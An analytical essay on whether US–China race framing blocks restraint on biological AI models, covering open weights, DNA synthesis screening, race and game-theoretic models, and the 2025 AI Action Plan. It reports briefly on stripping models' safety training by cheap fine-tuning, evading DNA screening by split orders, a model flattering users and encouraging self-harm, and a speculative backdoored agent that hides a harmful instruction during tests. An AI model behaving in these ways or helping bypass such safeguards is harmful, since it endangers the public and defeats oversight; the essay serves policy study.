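# US–China race framing and restraint on biological AI models

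## What restraint means in AI and biology, and how the China argument bears on it

Artificial intelligence helps biologists design proteins, read genomes and plan experiments, but some of the same systems could help someone make a biological weapon. Governments and companies can respond with restraint, meaning any deliberate limit on building, releasing or using a dangerous capability. In the United States, the debate over such limits has become tied to competition with China. Opponents of a limit often say that it would give an advantage to Chinese developers, who would not observe it. Critics answer that this argument blocks safeguards the country needs anyway. Others say that security language helped advance the rules on made-to-order DNA. Judging these claims about cause and effect takes some knowledge of the technology, because limits on chatbots, virus experiments and DNA orders burden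 different people and can be evaded in different ways.

### Two kinds of model

A general-purpose model is a large language model, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, that learns from text and can answer questions about many subjects, including biology. A biological AI model learns mainly from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and makes predictions about molecules or designs new ones. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) coined the term "biological design tools" for models that design molecules, and argued that the two kinds of model carry different risks.

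Sandbrink argues that language models widen the circle of people able to do harm. They gather scattered knowledge, explain it at a beginner's level and help when an experiment fails. His example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult whose biological weapons failed in the 1990s, possibly in part because its lead scientist did not grasp the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces. A chatbot can clear up that kind of confusion. Biological design tools mostly help people who are already skilled, and they may make the worst possible harm greater, up to pathogens more dangerous than any that have evolved. They might also make biological weapons predictable enough to interest a state. With both kinds of tool, more people could cause greater harm. Sandbrink called most of this speculative.

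The evidence since then is mixed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews a randomised study of 153 people in which access to language models did not significantly improve novices' success at laboratory tasks, though it brought modest gains at intermediate steps. In another study, on computer-based tasks, novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. So far, then, models have mainly helped with work done on a computer, although the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025 and is weak evidence about later ones. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) found that no available tool could design a virus from scratch, but researchers have since used genome models to generate working viruses that infect bacteria. According to Chan and colleagues, no published study has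 taken a new human pathogen from AI design through experimental validation.

The two kinds are also becoming harder to separate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes general-purpose agents that operate specialised biological tools through a chat window, which makes those tools accessible to less skilled users.

A developer can train a language model to decline dangerous requests, though imperfectly. A model that works on biological sequences has no representation of what the user intends, so it has no basis for refusing. This difference matters for policy because, according to Chan and colleagues, the safety of such models depends mostly on external controls over who gets access, which data go into training, and what happens to the output.

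### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and alter the model, and the developer can no longer control who does so. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with two OpenAI releases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 the company rolled back an update to GPT-4o, which ran on its own computers, after outside evaluators found that the model flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users download more than three million times a month.

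People who download a model can easily switch off filters that sit outside it, and they can remove its safety training with some further training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who removed the safety training from a large Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. But open weights also let people outside a few companies study and adapt advanced systems. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, made independent safety research possible on a system close to the frontier.

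Biological AI tools are normally released openly, so limiting access would be a departure from usual practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguard. It also reports that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. The last figure rests on a small number of tools. Chan and colleagues say that 57 leading tools were assessed, which means about thirteen had high misuse potential and about eight of those were fully open source. More tellingly, they note that the assessment found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely people could get it. Developers often publish by default, without having weighed the danger.

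### From a file to an organism

Engineers describe biological work as a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning. The National Academies found that AI helps most at the design stage, but a design on a computer cannot infect anyone. Somebody still has to make the DNA, put it into a living system, and find out whether it does what the model predicted, which it often does not. Laboratory skill, equipment and failed experiments are all barriers, though robotic laboratories may lower some of them.

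Most people who need DNA order it from a commercial supplier, which gives governments a checkpoint. Synthesis screening means checking both the ordered sequence and the customer before anything ships. It works whether the model that produced a dangerous design is open or closed, American or Chinese. But screening has relied heavily on comparing orders with known hazards, and AI can produce designs that look unfamiliar. Suppliers have patched their software, but Chan and colleagues expect the pressure on screening to continue. Benchtop machines that print DNA in the user's own laboratory could also let users bypass suppliers.

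### Three places to apply restraint, and who pays

The first place to apply restraint is the model and its training data. A developer can keep the weights private, admit only vetted researchers, add filters or leave sensitive data out of training. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released general-purpose models with extra biological safeguards, because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to a novice or had triggered an early warning. Such measures take effort and may lose the developer some users. They can also hinder scientists, since the knowledge that helps a weapon-maker also helps someone working on a vaccine, and Sandbrink warned that exclusive access could entrench inequality. Limits on data shift the burden to the people who produce and use pathogen data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) acknowledges that such requirements have been cumbersome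 in the past, and proposes controlling only the small part of the data most prone to misuse.

Restraint can also apply to laboratory research, specifically what the US government calls dangerous gain-of-function research: experiments that could make a biological agent more harmful, with significant consequences for society. Scientists and institutions bear the burden when their projects stop, as does the public if those projects would have led to treatments. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a White House policy of July 2026 that covers plans to create or modify such an agent, including plans that began on a computer. The policy does not cover purely computational work, even building models that could design new agents, unless an "entity of concern" such as a country of concern takes part. This exception applies regardless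 of how powerful the model is.

When DNA synthesis orders are screened, suppliers pay for the checks, and customers have more paperwork and fewer vendors to choose from. The White House screening policy of November 2026 requires recipients of federal life-sciences money to buy from certified suppliers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the policy puts the duties on suppliers and customers, and not necessarily on model developers. No single federal law covers the whole field.

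The argument that "China will do it anyway" may hold for some limits but not others. It depends on substitution, which happens when users turn to an equivalent model or supplier that the limit does not bind. Downloading a different model takes minutes, if an equivalent one exists. Moving a research programme abroad takes people, money and a suitable laboratory. A buyer can order DNA from a foreign or unscreened supplier, but the DNA still has to be shipped.

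### Race framing and threat framing

Race framing means arguing for or against a policy by whether it helps the United States stay ahead of China. Senator Ted Cruz used it when he announced a 2025 hearing on "Winning the AI Race," saying that America would beat China if it could "outrace them in innovation" and spare its developers European-style rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which quotes him, argues that officials and companies use such language to oppose regulation.

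Threat framing justifies a policy by the need to keep biological weapons from anyone, whether a terrorist, a criminal or a state. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, mostly uses this framing. It discusses DeepSeek at some length, but as a model with weak guardrails that a malicious user could exploit. An argument that mentions China can use either framing. A warning that a Chinese military laboratory might build a weapon is threat framing, while a warning that Chinese biotechnology firms will take the lead is race framing.

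Many texts combine race framing with calls for restraint. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that competition with China "makes American dominance essential" and that the country cannot give up its advantage for the sake of caution. It also recommends outside audits of frontier models and mandatory screening of all orders, including private ones, for synthetic DNA and RNA longer than 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code). The case for screening rests mostly on the risk of misuse and would stand without the sentences on China. But the race framing adds a condition that no safeguard may slow American innovation, which can weaken the restraint the paper recommends.

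Fear of a laboratory accident is a further motive that belongs to neither category. Lu and Lewis, in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, point out that in 2025 the White House blamed the COVID pandemic on a leak from a laboratory in Wuhan, and that this belief may make American officials unusually keen to reduce biological risk. This motive involves China but not competition with it, so counting every reference to Wuhan as race framing would overstate how many limits came from the race.

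### The causal test

For each limit, the question is whether the government or company would have adopted, dropped or weakened it without the China argument. This is harder to determine than whether somebody made the argument, because officials give several reasons for most decisions, and some would have been enough alone.

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* recounts. Thin evidence is a reason not to restrict them regardless of China, and so is commercial interest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic who holds that many prominent promoters of the race story stand to gain from it through investment and permissive rules. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI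 Race* (2026) cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the claim that the story of a race to superintelligence is almost entirely the work of US-associated actors. If both are right, the China argument might still have persuaded officials who would otherwise have regulated, or it might have had no effect and only been used to justify a decision that lobbying and a dislike of regulation had already produced.

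Whether the China argument is true is a separate question from whether it defeats a limit. A limit could be voted down for other reasons even if it would make the US lose ground to China, and the argument could decide the vote even if it is false.

No single kind of evidence settles the causal question. Strategic theory can show when one country's restraint leaves it worse off, given assumptions about what each side wants and can see. It cannot establish that those assumptions hold for biology, or that any official reasoned that way. Policy texts are better evidence of officials' reasoning, since they record which justification officials gave for each measure. But a line about beating China is easy to add, and drafters may include it to win over readers whose support they need.

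Policy history shows the order of events. If a proposal was already moving before anyone linked it to China, the race cannot have started it, though it may have helped get it adopted. Comparing measures also helps, because if one administration, with one attitude to China, tightens some limits and loosens others, that attitude alone cannot explain the difference. Such comparisons are hard to interpret, however, because the measures also differ in cost, legal authority and how well organised their opponents are.

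Model releases and tests can show whether an unrestricted model exists that could substitute for a restricted one, and how their scores compare. But scores on a written test are a poor guide to what a malicious user could do in a laboratory, and a release date doesn't show what the developer would have done if a rival had held back. Past cases of restraint in weapons or science prove that some outcomes are possible, but there are few of them, and each differs from AI in how easily one side could check on the other and how much each side gave up by stopping.

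## When one country's restraint cedes ground: the strategic argument

The claim that American restraint cedes ground to China usually appears as a slogan, which makes it hard to test. Written out for a biological AI model, it has four premises:

1. An equivalent foreign model exists or soon will.
2. A limit costs American developers more than it costs people who want to misuse the model.
3. The American lead itself protects security, so losing it is a harm.
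4. China will not adopt a matching limit.

If all four hold, a limit leaves the world about as dangerous as before and the United States weaker. If one fails, whether the limit is worthwhile depends on how large its costs and benefits are.

### Who makes the argument

The best-known versions of this argument concern AI in general. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI is Chinese global dominance. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article critical of the race story, collects this and many similar statements. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said in January 2025 that President Trump was right to rescind the Biden administration's AI order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". In 2024 Andreessen's firm paid for a website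 that told Californians a state bill requiring safety tests before release would "let China take the lead on AI".

AI companies have made similar arguments. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House, in which the company warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries.

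Versions of this argument specific to biology are rarer and mostly concern industry. In TIME's *The U.S. Can't Afford to Lose the Biotech Race with China*, members of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology compare biotechnology with semiconductors, where the American share of manufacturing fell from nearly 40% in 1990 to just over 10%. They want an investment fund for start-ups and better briefings from the intelligence agencies, but they do not discuss AI models.

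Drew Endy of Stanford's Hoover Institution comes closer to making this argument. An AI-assisted digest in The Washington Times (2025) reports his view that developers could finish "operating systems for life" within 1,000 days, in either the United States or Shenzhen, and that whoever finishes first will have an advantage. The digest also blames overregulation for driving research abroad. But Endy's own examples are about resources. Within six years, a colleague in China obtained the capital, land and approvals for a national laboratory that now employs more than 2,500 people, while Endy was still looking for money to take on a second doctoral student. Dropping a limit on model weights would not have helped him. He also warns that anyone may one day be able to obtain any toxin or pathogen, so his views offer little support for doing without safeguards.

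### How well the premises fit together

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, disputes the idea that a lead in AI lasts. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on chatbots' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. This happened even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. These figures are old and measure chatbots, so they are weak evidence of which country is better at designing proteins.

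If Chinese developers catch up within months, an American limit will soon stop keeping anything from misusers, but the lead that the limit endangers will also be short. Anyone who uses both points against the limit has to explain why a few months of American advantage are worth more than delaying a would-be attacker by a few months.

One possible answer from defenders of the lead is that some early advantages do not fade. Puglisi (2024), in *China's Biotechnology Goals*, argues that neglecting a young industry can leave a country dependent on "chokepoint" ingredients or data, and that a later entrant cannot recover from this dependence. That is plausible for drug manufacturing, but it is less clear why publishing the weights of a virus model would secure a lasting advantage.

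Another argument is that a country gains influence when others build on its models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds a substantial presence of Chinese-origin models in American scientific research and argues that leadership depends partly on supplying the models that researchers build on. Nvidia and other companies say much the same about open models. I think this is the best reason to believe that limits on open weights weaken a country's competitive position.

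 The cost would be small, however, if the limit covered only the few most hazardous biological models and left the rest open.

The record on reciprocity is mixed. Abiri notes that in July 2023 Beijing dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI, apparently to help its own developers, but kept security assessments, algorithm filings and strict content rules. China does restrain its developers when that suits the Party, though these rules mainly protect political control. A government may also match another country's limit without any promise to do so, because it has its own reasons to restrict a danger.

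### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careful teams would be in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a number μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winning team's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

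Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows anyone's capability and one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ per unit of safety cut. Winning is worth se more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the gain per unit is se/μ. But with probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and then the cut only makes its own project more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that number is above 1.

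With μ = 1, two teams at maximum enmity choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. If enmity falls by half, both teams choose full safety. Five teams at maximum enmity choose a safety level of only 0.2, which makes the chance of disaster 80%. If the two hostile teams learn their capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to gamble.

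The model's rules also show what one team loses by restraining itself alone, a case that Armstrong and colleagues do not work out. If one of the two hostile teams moves to full safety while the other stays at 0.5, its chance of winning drops from 50% to 12.5% and its expected payoff halves, from 0.25 to 0.125. The chance of disaster falls only from 50% to about 44%. Under these conditions the ceding-ground argument is right, because one-sided restraint hurts the team that adopts it and does little to prevent disaster. Both teams would benefit if they moved to full safety together, since each one's expected payoff would double to 0.5.

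These conditions don't fit biology well. In the model, there is a single winner and only the winner can cause a disaster, but a biological AI model from the fifth-best developer could still help an attacker. Maximum enmity is also hard to defend here, because it would mean that a Chinese company's success in designing medicines was as bad as a catastrophe.

*The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2025 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argues that the actual race to human-level AI is mostly between American companies. A federal limit could bind all of them at once and remove their fear of losing to one another.

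### How talk of a race can start one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of a real race from those of race rhetoric, and warned that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. A commentary from CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, argued that the perception of a race was more dangerous than falling behind, because it would push every country to deploy unsafe systems. In the Armstrong model's terms, race rhetoric raises enmity, and teams respond by choosing less safety.

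*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China may not be racing now but may feel compelled to if the race narrative takes hold. Some evidence supports the first part. Transformer reports that China's AI+ Initiative, its main blueprint for AI, does not mention human-level AI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI applications through the economy. The evidence for the second part is thinner. One Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said that the American AI Action Plan's opening line about a race for dominance made it harder to argue for safeguards in China.

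China's leaders plainly want to compete in AI, even if they have not committed to a race for superintelligence, so the stronger claim, that Americans invented the rivalry, goes too far. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. Several accounts that call the race a fiction also draw on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work, so they do not count as independent confirmation. One is Transformer's article, whose author is writing a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh.

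### Whether a pandemic fits the prisoner's dilemma

Arms races often resemble a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by abandoning restraint whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had held back. A pandemic complicates the comparison because it would hit both countries, including the one that had gained an advantage by dropping its limits.

To see when the comparison holds, let g be the competitive gain to a country that drops its limit while its rival keeps one, and suppose the rival loses the same amount. Let h be the expected pandemic harm to each country when a dangerous model is freely available.

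Suppose each country's unrestricted models add their own harm h. If g exceeds h, both countries drop their limits and end up worse off than if both had kept them, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If h exceeds g, each country keeps its limit out of self-interest, whatever the other does.

Now suppose that one unrestricted model is enough to supply every misuser. If China has no limit, an American limit prevents no misuse and gives up g, so the United States will drop it. But if China has a limit and h exceeds g, the United States does best by keeping its own. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Mutual restraint and mutual abandonment are both stable once the two sides expect them.

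Countries that face a shared danger may or may not cooperate, and their beliefs matter a great deal. *A Theory of International AI Coordination* models the problem as games whose payoffs depend on the benefits and harms that each side perceives. Race rhetoric does the most damage in an assurance game, where each side prefers to hold back if the other does, because it can persuade each government that the other never will.

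### A break-even calculation

How much substitution does it take to make a limit pointless? The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. A limit pays when

(1 − s) × d > c + r

where s is the share of misusers who have a substitute, d the harm that the limit would avert if there were no substitutes, c its direct cost and r the loss of competitive position. (Here s no longer stands for safety.) The limit therefore pays as long as s stays below 1 − (c + r)/d.

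| Illustrative case | d | c + r | The limit pays while s is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on a dangerous model (c = 5, r = 10) | 100 | 15 | 0.85 |
| Cheap measure, such as synthesis screening | 100 | 2 | 0.98 |
| Limit on a less dangerous model (c = 5, r = 10) | 20 | 15 | 0.25 |

The limit in the first row, on a dangerous model, still does more good than harm when four in five misusers can go elsewhere, so opponents must show more than that some substitutes exist. For a model of modest danger, a limit is no longer worthwhile if a quarter of misusers have substitutes. This favours narrow limits on the most hazardous models over broad ones.

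Biological models may be especially easy to replace, since developers usually release them openly and, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes, they often need less computing power. The value of a limit also depends on how soon a substitute appears. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Suppose that a limit lasts three years, that harm and cost build up evenly, and that misusers have no substitute during the lag and a perfect one afterwards. With a 22-month lag, the average s is 0.39 and the limit in the first row is easily worthwhile. With a 5-month lag, the average rises to 0.86 and the limit narrowly stops being worthwhile. The estimate concerns general-purpose models, so for biology the calculation shows only how sensitive the result is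 to the lag.

Screening passes more easily because it imposes a smaller burden. A scientist who orders harmless DNA loses some time to paperwork but hardly falls behind a Chinese competitor. At a combined burden of 2, screening would be worthwhile even if 97 misusers in 100 could find an unscreened supplier. Someone can therefore consistently accept the China argument against a model limit and still support screening.

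The formula simplifies a lot. It weights all misusers equally, although a state laboratory can find or build a substitute more easily than a lone amateur and may do more harm with it. It holds s fixed, although an American limit might encourage Chinese developers to hold back, or louder race rhetoric might encourage them to release more. It also covers each measure separately, although a model limit prevents less harm if screening already stops most dangerous orders.

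The formula also does not compare a limit with other uses of the same effort. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British AI regulation, describes two approaches to biological tools. A government can restrict the riskiest ones to researchers with relevant expertise, or it can prepare society for wide access to them. A limit might pass the break-even test and still do less good than better detection of outbreaks.

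### Two opposite replies

Critics fault the ceding-ground argument for different reasons, one being that competition with China crowds out defence against disease. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *A Biotech Blind Spot* argues that American biotechnology policy has become reactive and fragmented, and that its focus on China puts biodefence, health care and public health second. It calls for a national strategy that gives more weight to civilian uses, including early detection of pathogens and faster development of countermeasures.

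The same essay also contains evidence against the worry that a focus on China crowds out biodefence. It acknowledges that the China framing wins votes from both parties, and notes that the House of Representatives passed 25 bills aimed at the Chinese Communist Party in a single week in 2024. If the framing can help pass a bill on semiconductors, it could presumably help pass one on biodefence. The worry is reasonable, but the essay does not identify a biodefence programme that lost money because of the focus on China, so it does not establish that crowding out has happened. It also concerns investment in biotechnology, not limits on AI.

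The opposite reply is that, given the rivalry, America should close its models and data so that China cannot use them. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models despite a licence prohibiting it. Puglisi wants new rules for sharing genomic data and clinical samples, and stronger protection of American research against theft. The commissioners writing in TIME describe recommendations meant to speed up American biotechnology and slow China's.

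In the break-even formula, this denial argument makes r negative, because closing a model now improves America's position. With c = 5 and r = −10, the limit has a net benefit even if everyone who would misuse the model has a substitute. Sacks and Nvidia would make r positive, since they want the world to run on American technology. Both positions use race framing, so an official cannot decide from the framing alone whether to open a model or close it.

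Denying China access is an imperfect safeguard against terrorism, however, because a rule that keeps genomic data from Chinese institutions may leave an American misuser with full access. With open weights, by contrast, a developer cannot check the nationality of everyone who copies the file, so keeping them from China means keeping them from the public, including terrorists. Data then become the weak point. Chan and colleagues describe researchers who got around a model's data filtering by training it further on data from 110 harmful human viruses.

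### Whether restricting open weights reduces safety

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) goes further than the competitive argument and claims that restricting access can make AI less safe. People who lose legitimate access and have no supervised alternative, he argues, turn to foreign providers, smuggled hardware and unauthorised tools, which moves their activity to places where nobody can audit it.

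His evidence shows that people evade controls. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. But neither example involves biology or a limit on open weights. The smuggling figure does not show how much trade the controls prevented, and employees' use of prohibited AI tools is weak evidence of how someone planning an attack would behave.

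The visibility argument also counts against open release. Gomes acknowledges that people can run downloaded models on their own computers, without the monitoring that cloud services allow. Restriction can therefore hide a hosted service's customers, but not people who already had the weights, because nobody could see their use before.

He also argues that restricting weights doesn't address the real weakness, since further training can remove safeguards even without a copy of the weights. Researchers removed them from a closed OpenAI model by training it on ten examples through the company's own service, for less than $0.20. This is a serious flaw in hosted models, but the host, unlike a developer that has published its weights, can inspect the training data, close the account or withdraw the service.

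Gomes would put controls in the chips themselves, starting with a secure record of every training run above a set amount of computing. But many biological models need little computing and could fall below that threshold.

His condition about supervised alternatives is the defensible part of his argument. He expects monitored access to keep more users where someone can audit them, although determined evaders would still leave. Özcan and colleagues take a compatible position, proposing that developers open a model further only as they demonstrate its safety. For a hazardous biological model, that would mean giving vetted researchers a workable way to use it before closing the public download. Without that access, legitimate scientists would have the strongest reason to switch to an unrestricted foreign model, and American developers would lose users without necessarily stopping an attacker.

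## How the 2025 AI Action Plan joined the race with biosecurity

In July 2025 the White House published an AI strategy titled "Winning the Race". Most of it is about keeping the United States ahead in AI, but it ends with a page of recommendations for preventing biological attacks. Because the document covers both aims, readers can compare which measures officials justified by competition and which by the danger of an attack.

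McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), a law firm's client alert, describes the plan's contents as nonbinding policy goals. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an AI policy database, notes that the plan applies mainly to the government and not to private companies. Because the plan is not a law, a clause has an effect only when an agency acts on it, for instance by attaching a condition to research grants.

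### Where the race language appears

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by saying that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". It compares this race to the space race and argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Michael Kratsios (the president's science adviser), David Sacks, and Marco Rubio (as national security adviser) signed the plan.

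The AI Action Plan names China in only three places, none of which concerns biology: on testing Chinese models for censorship and party talking points, on the growth of China's electricity grid, and on Chinese companies' influence over international standards. The introduction does not mention China, and elsewhere the plan refers to "competitors", "rivals" or "adversaries". Commentators nonetheless took the rival to be China. Ford's *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) and *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, both described the goal as American supremacy in a race with China.

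The plan mostly uses race language to justify removing limits and building things. It argues that American companies must be free of red tape to maintain global leadership, so agencies should repeal rules that hinder AI and avoid sending AI money to states with burdensome rules. The race also serves as a reason to export American AI to allies and speed up permits for data centres. The plan uses it to support some restrictions as well, chiefly export controls that deny adversaries advanced chips.

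The introduction also states that the country must keep its technology from being "misused or stolen by malicious actors", a principle that doesn't depend on the race. The biosecurity page addresses misuse by warning that AI could give malicious actors new ways to make harmful pathogens, and it doesn't name a country or mention competition. The page uses threat framing in a document that otherwise relies heavily on race framing.

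### What each clause on biology does

R Street counts more than 90 policy goals in the plan, three of them on the biosecurity page. Several clauses under headings about science, data or open models also affect biology.

The plan would require institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from suppliers that screen both orders and customers. The government would enforce this rather than rely on suppliers' own declarations. The Biden White House's 2024 Framework also tied federal research money to buying from DNA suppliers that screen, but a supplier could qualify by declaring that it complied. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticised that arrangement and called for outside assessors to stress-test the screening.

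The clause applies directly to laboratories with federal funding and indirectly to the suppliers that want their business. A company that receives no federal research money could still buy from any supplier, and the clause doesn't limit any AI model. As written, it is broader than the Biden rule because the plan refers to funding for scientific research of any kind. *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a web page from the federal health agency ASPR, describes the Biden rule as a condition of life-sciences funding.

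Under the plan, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would bring government and industry together to design a way for DNA suppliers to share data, so that they can spot fraudulent or malicious customers. The clause does not require any supplier to share data, and it places no limit on AI models.

In *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Melissa Hopkins interprets this clause as a response to split orders. A customer can divide a dangerous sequence into fragments and order them from different companies, none of which can see that the pieces fit together. The plan mentions only customers. Sharing names would let a supplier warn others about a buyer it had turned away, but catching a split order from a buyer with a clean record would require comparing the sequences. Hopkins proposes that the National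 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) appoint a third party to run a database of suspicious fragments. Suppliers would send reports to the database but, to protect customers' privacy, could not see one another's orders. She expects this to require funding from Congress.

**Tests of American models.** The biosecurity page also calls for new and updated tests of AI systems for national security risks, repeating a sentence from the plan's section on frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, would work on these tests with security agencies and research institutions. CAISI would examine frontier models for risks that include biological weapons, "in partnership with" their developers. Hopkins describes the agreements behind such tests as voluntary, and the plan doesn't specify what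 should happen if a model does badly. Poor results could give officials grounds to limit a model, but the tests wouldn't impose any limit themselves.

The plan justifies the tests with both race framing and threat framing. It argues that because America leads in AI, the risks in American models are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. The plan therefore treats the American lead as a reason to examine American models closely, although elsewhere it treats that lead as a reason to leave developers alone.

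Most frontier systems are language models, so CAISI might never evaluate a biological AI model. Hopkins argues that a very small number of biological models deserve the same attention. She identifies Evo 2, a genome model trained with about 2.25 × 10²⁴ computing operations, as the largest at the time. Developers use more computation to train frontier language models, but she warns that biological training data may give a smaller model more worrying abilities. She also wants CAISI to focus on risks that could cause a pandemic, because running dozens of tests for lesser harms would be expensive and hard to sustain.

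CAISI would also examine adversaries' AI systems for security flaws, backdoors and malign influence, and compare their abilities with those of American systems. The clause does not limit either country's models or mention biological weapons, although a comparison of abilities could cover such weapons. Hopkins imagines a hostile state releasing an AI agent that behaves well in tests but has a hidden instruction to make a pandemic pathogen when a scientist asks for something less harmful. Her evidence is a study in which language models concealed their behaviour during safety training, so the biological scenario remains speculative.

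The plan promises a "supportive environment" for open-weight models and leaves the decision about release to developers. Some of its reasons are unrelated to rivalry. Start-ups can use open models without depending on one provider, organisations can keep sensitive data to themselves, and academics need the weights for rigorous experiments. The competitive reason is that open models could become global standards and therefore have "geostrategic value". The recommended actions are to improve access to computing and help small businesses adopt open models. These actions direct federal agencies, place no obligations on developers, and make no exception for biological models.

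Hopkins doubts that small businesses would typically adopt dangerous biological models. She still wants CAISI to set standards for hazardous biological data before anyone promotes open biological models, because users can retrain them on public data.

The AI Action Plan comes closest to applying its race framing to biology when it says that other countries, including adversaries, "have raced ahead of us in amassing vast troves of scientific data". In response, it recommends minimum quality standards for biological data used in AI training. It also suggests exploring a programme to sequence the genomes of life on federal lands, which would help train future biological models. It assigns both tasks to government bodies. Another clause would require federally funded researchers to disclose the "non-proprietary, non-sensitive" datasets their AI models use, but the plan doesn't define which data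 are sensitive.

The sequencing programme would cover "all biological domains". Biologists normally use that phrase for bacteria, archaea and organisms with complex cells, so it is unclear whether viruses are included. Hopkins recommends leaving out potential pandemic pathogens or restricting access to their data, as the international database GISAID does for influenza. She also notes that a national commission on biotechnology accused China of exploiting public data while closing off its own. If that is right, publishing the American genomes could help Chinese developers train better models, so competition with China is in this case an argument for restraint.

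The plan also recommends federal investment in automated laboratories that scientists can operate through the cloud, including for biology. These laboratories reduce the skill needed to run an experiment. Hopkins wants them to verify samples, record what each user does and check who their customers are, but the plan attaches none of these conditions.

None of these clauses stops or delays the release of a model. The only enforceable duty they create concerns the purchase of DNA.

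### What biosecurity groups asked for

In February 2025, the White House had invited comments on the future plan. Two organisations that work on biological threats sent detailed responses, each with four main requests. *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment* (Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby, 2025) came from the Johns Hopkins center, and *Public Comment* (Carter and Teran) came from NTI, a nonprofit concerned with nuclear and biological dangers. Both organisations wanted to preserve the AI Safety Institute, which CAISI later replaced.

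| Request | Who made it | What the plan contains |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or strengthen the 2024 Framework | Both | Screening as a condition of federal research money, with enforcement |
| Give the federal AI testing body a central role in biosecurity | Both | Tests by CAISI, but no promise of money and no priority for pandemic risks |
| Research safeguards for biological models and AI agents | Carter and Teran | General research on AI control and robustness, with no mention of biological models |
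| Lead international work on AI safety and DNA screening | Carter and Teran | Work with allies on screening, but no similar goal for AI safety |
| Invest in data and computing | Hopkins and colleagues | Yes, without specific safeguards for dangerous biological data |
| Train people in both AI and biology | Hopkins and colleagues | Recruitment of AI researchers, with no mention of biology |

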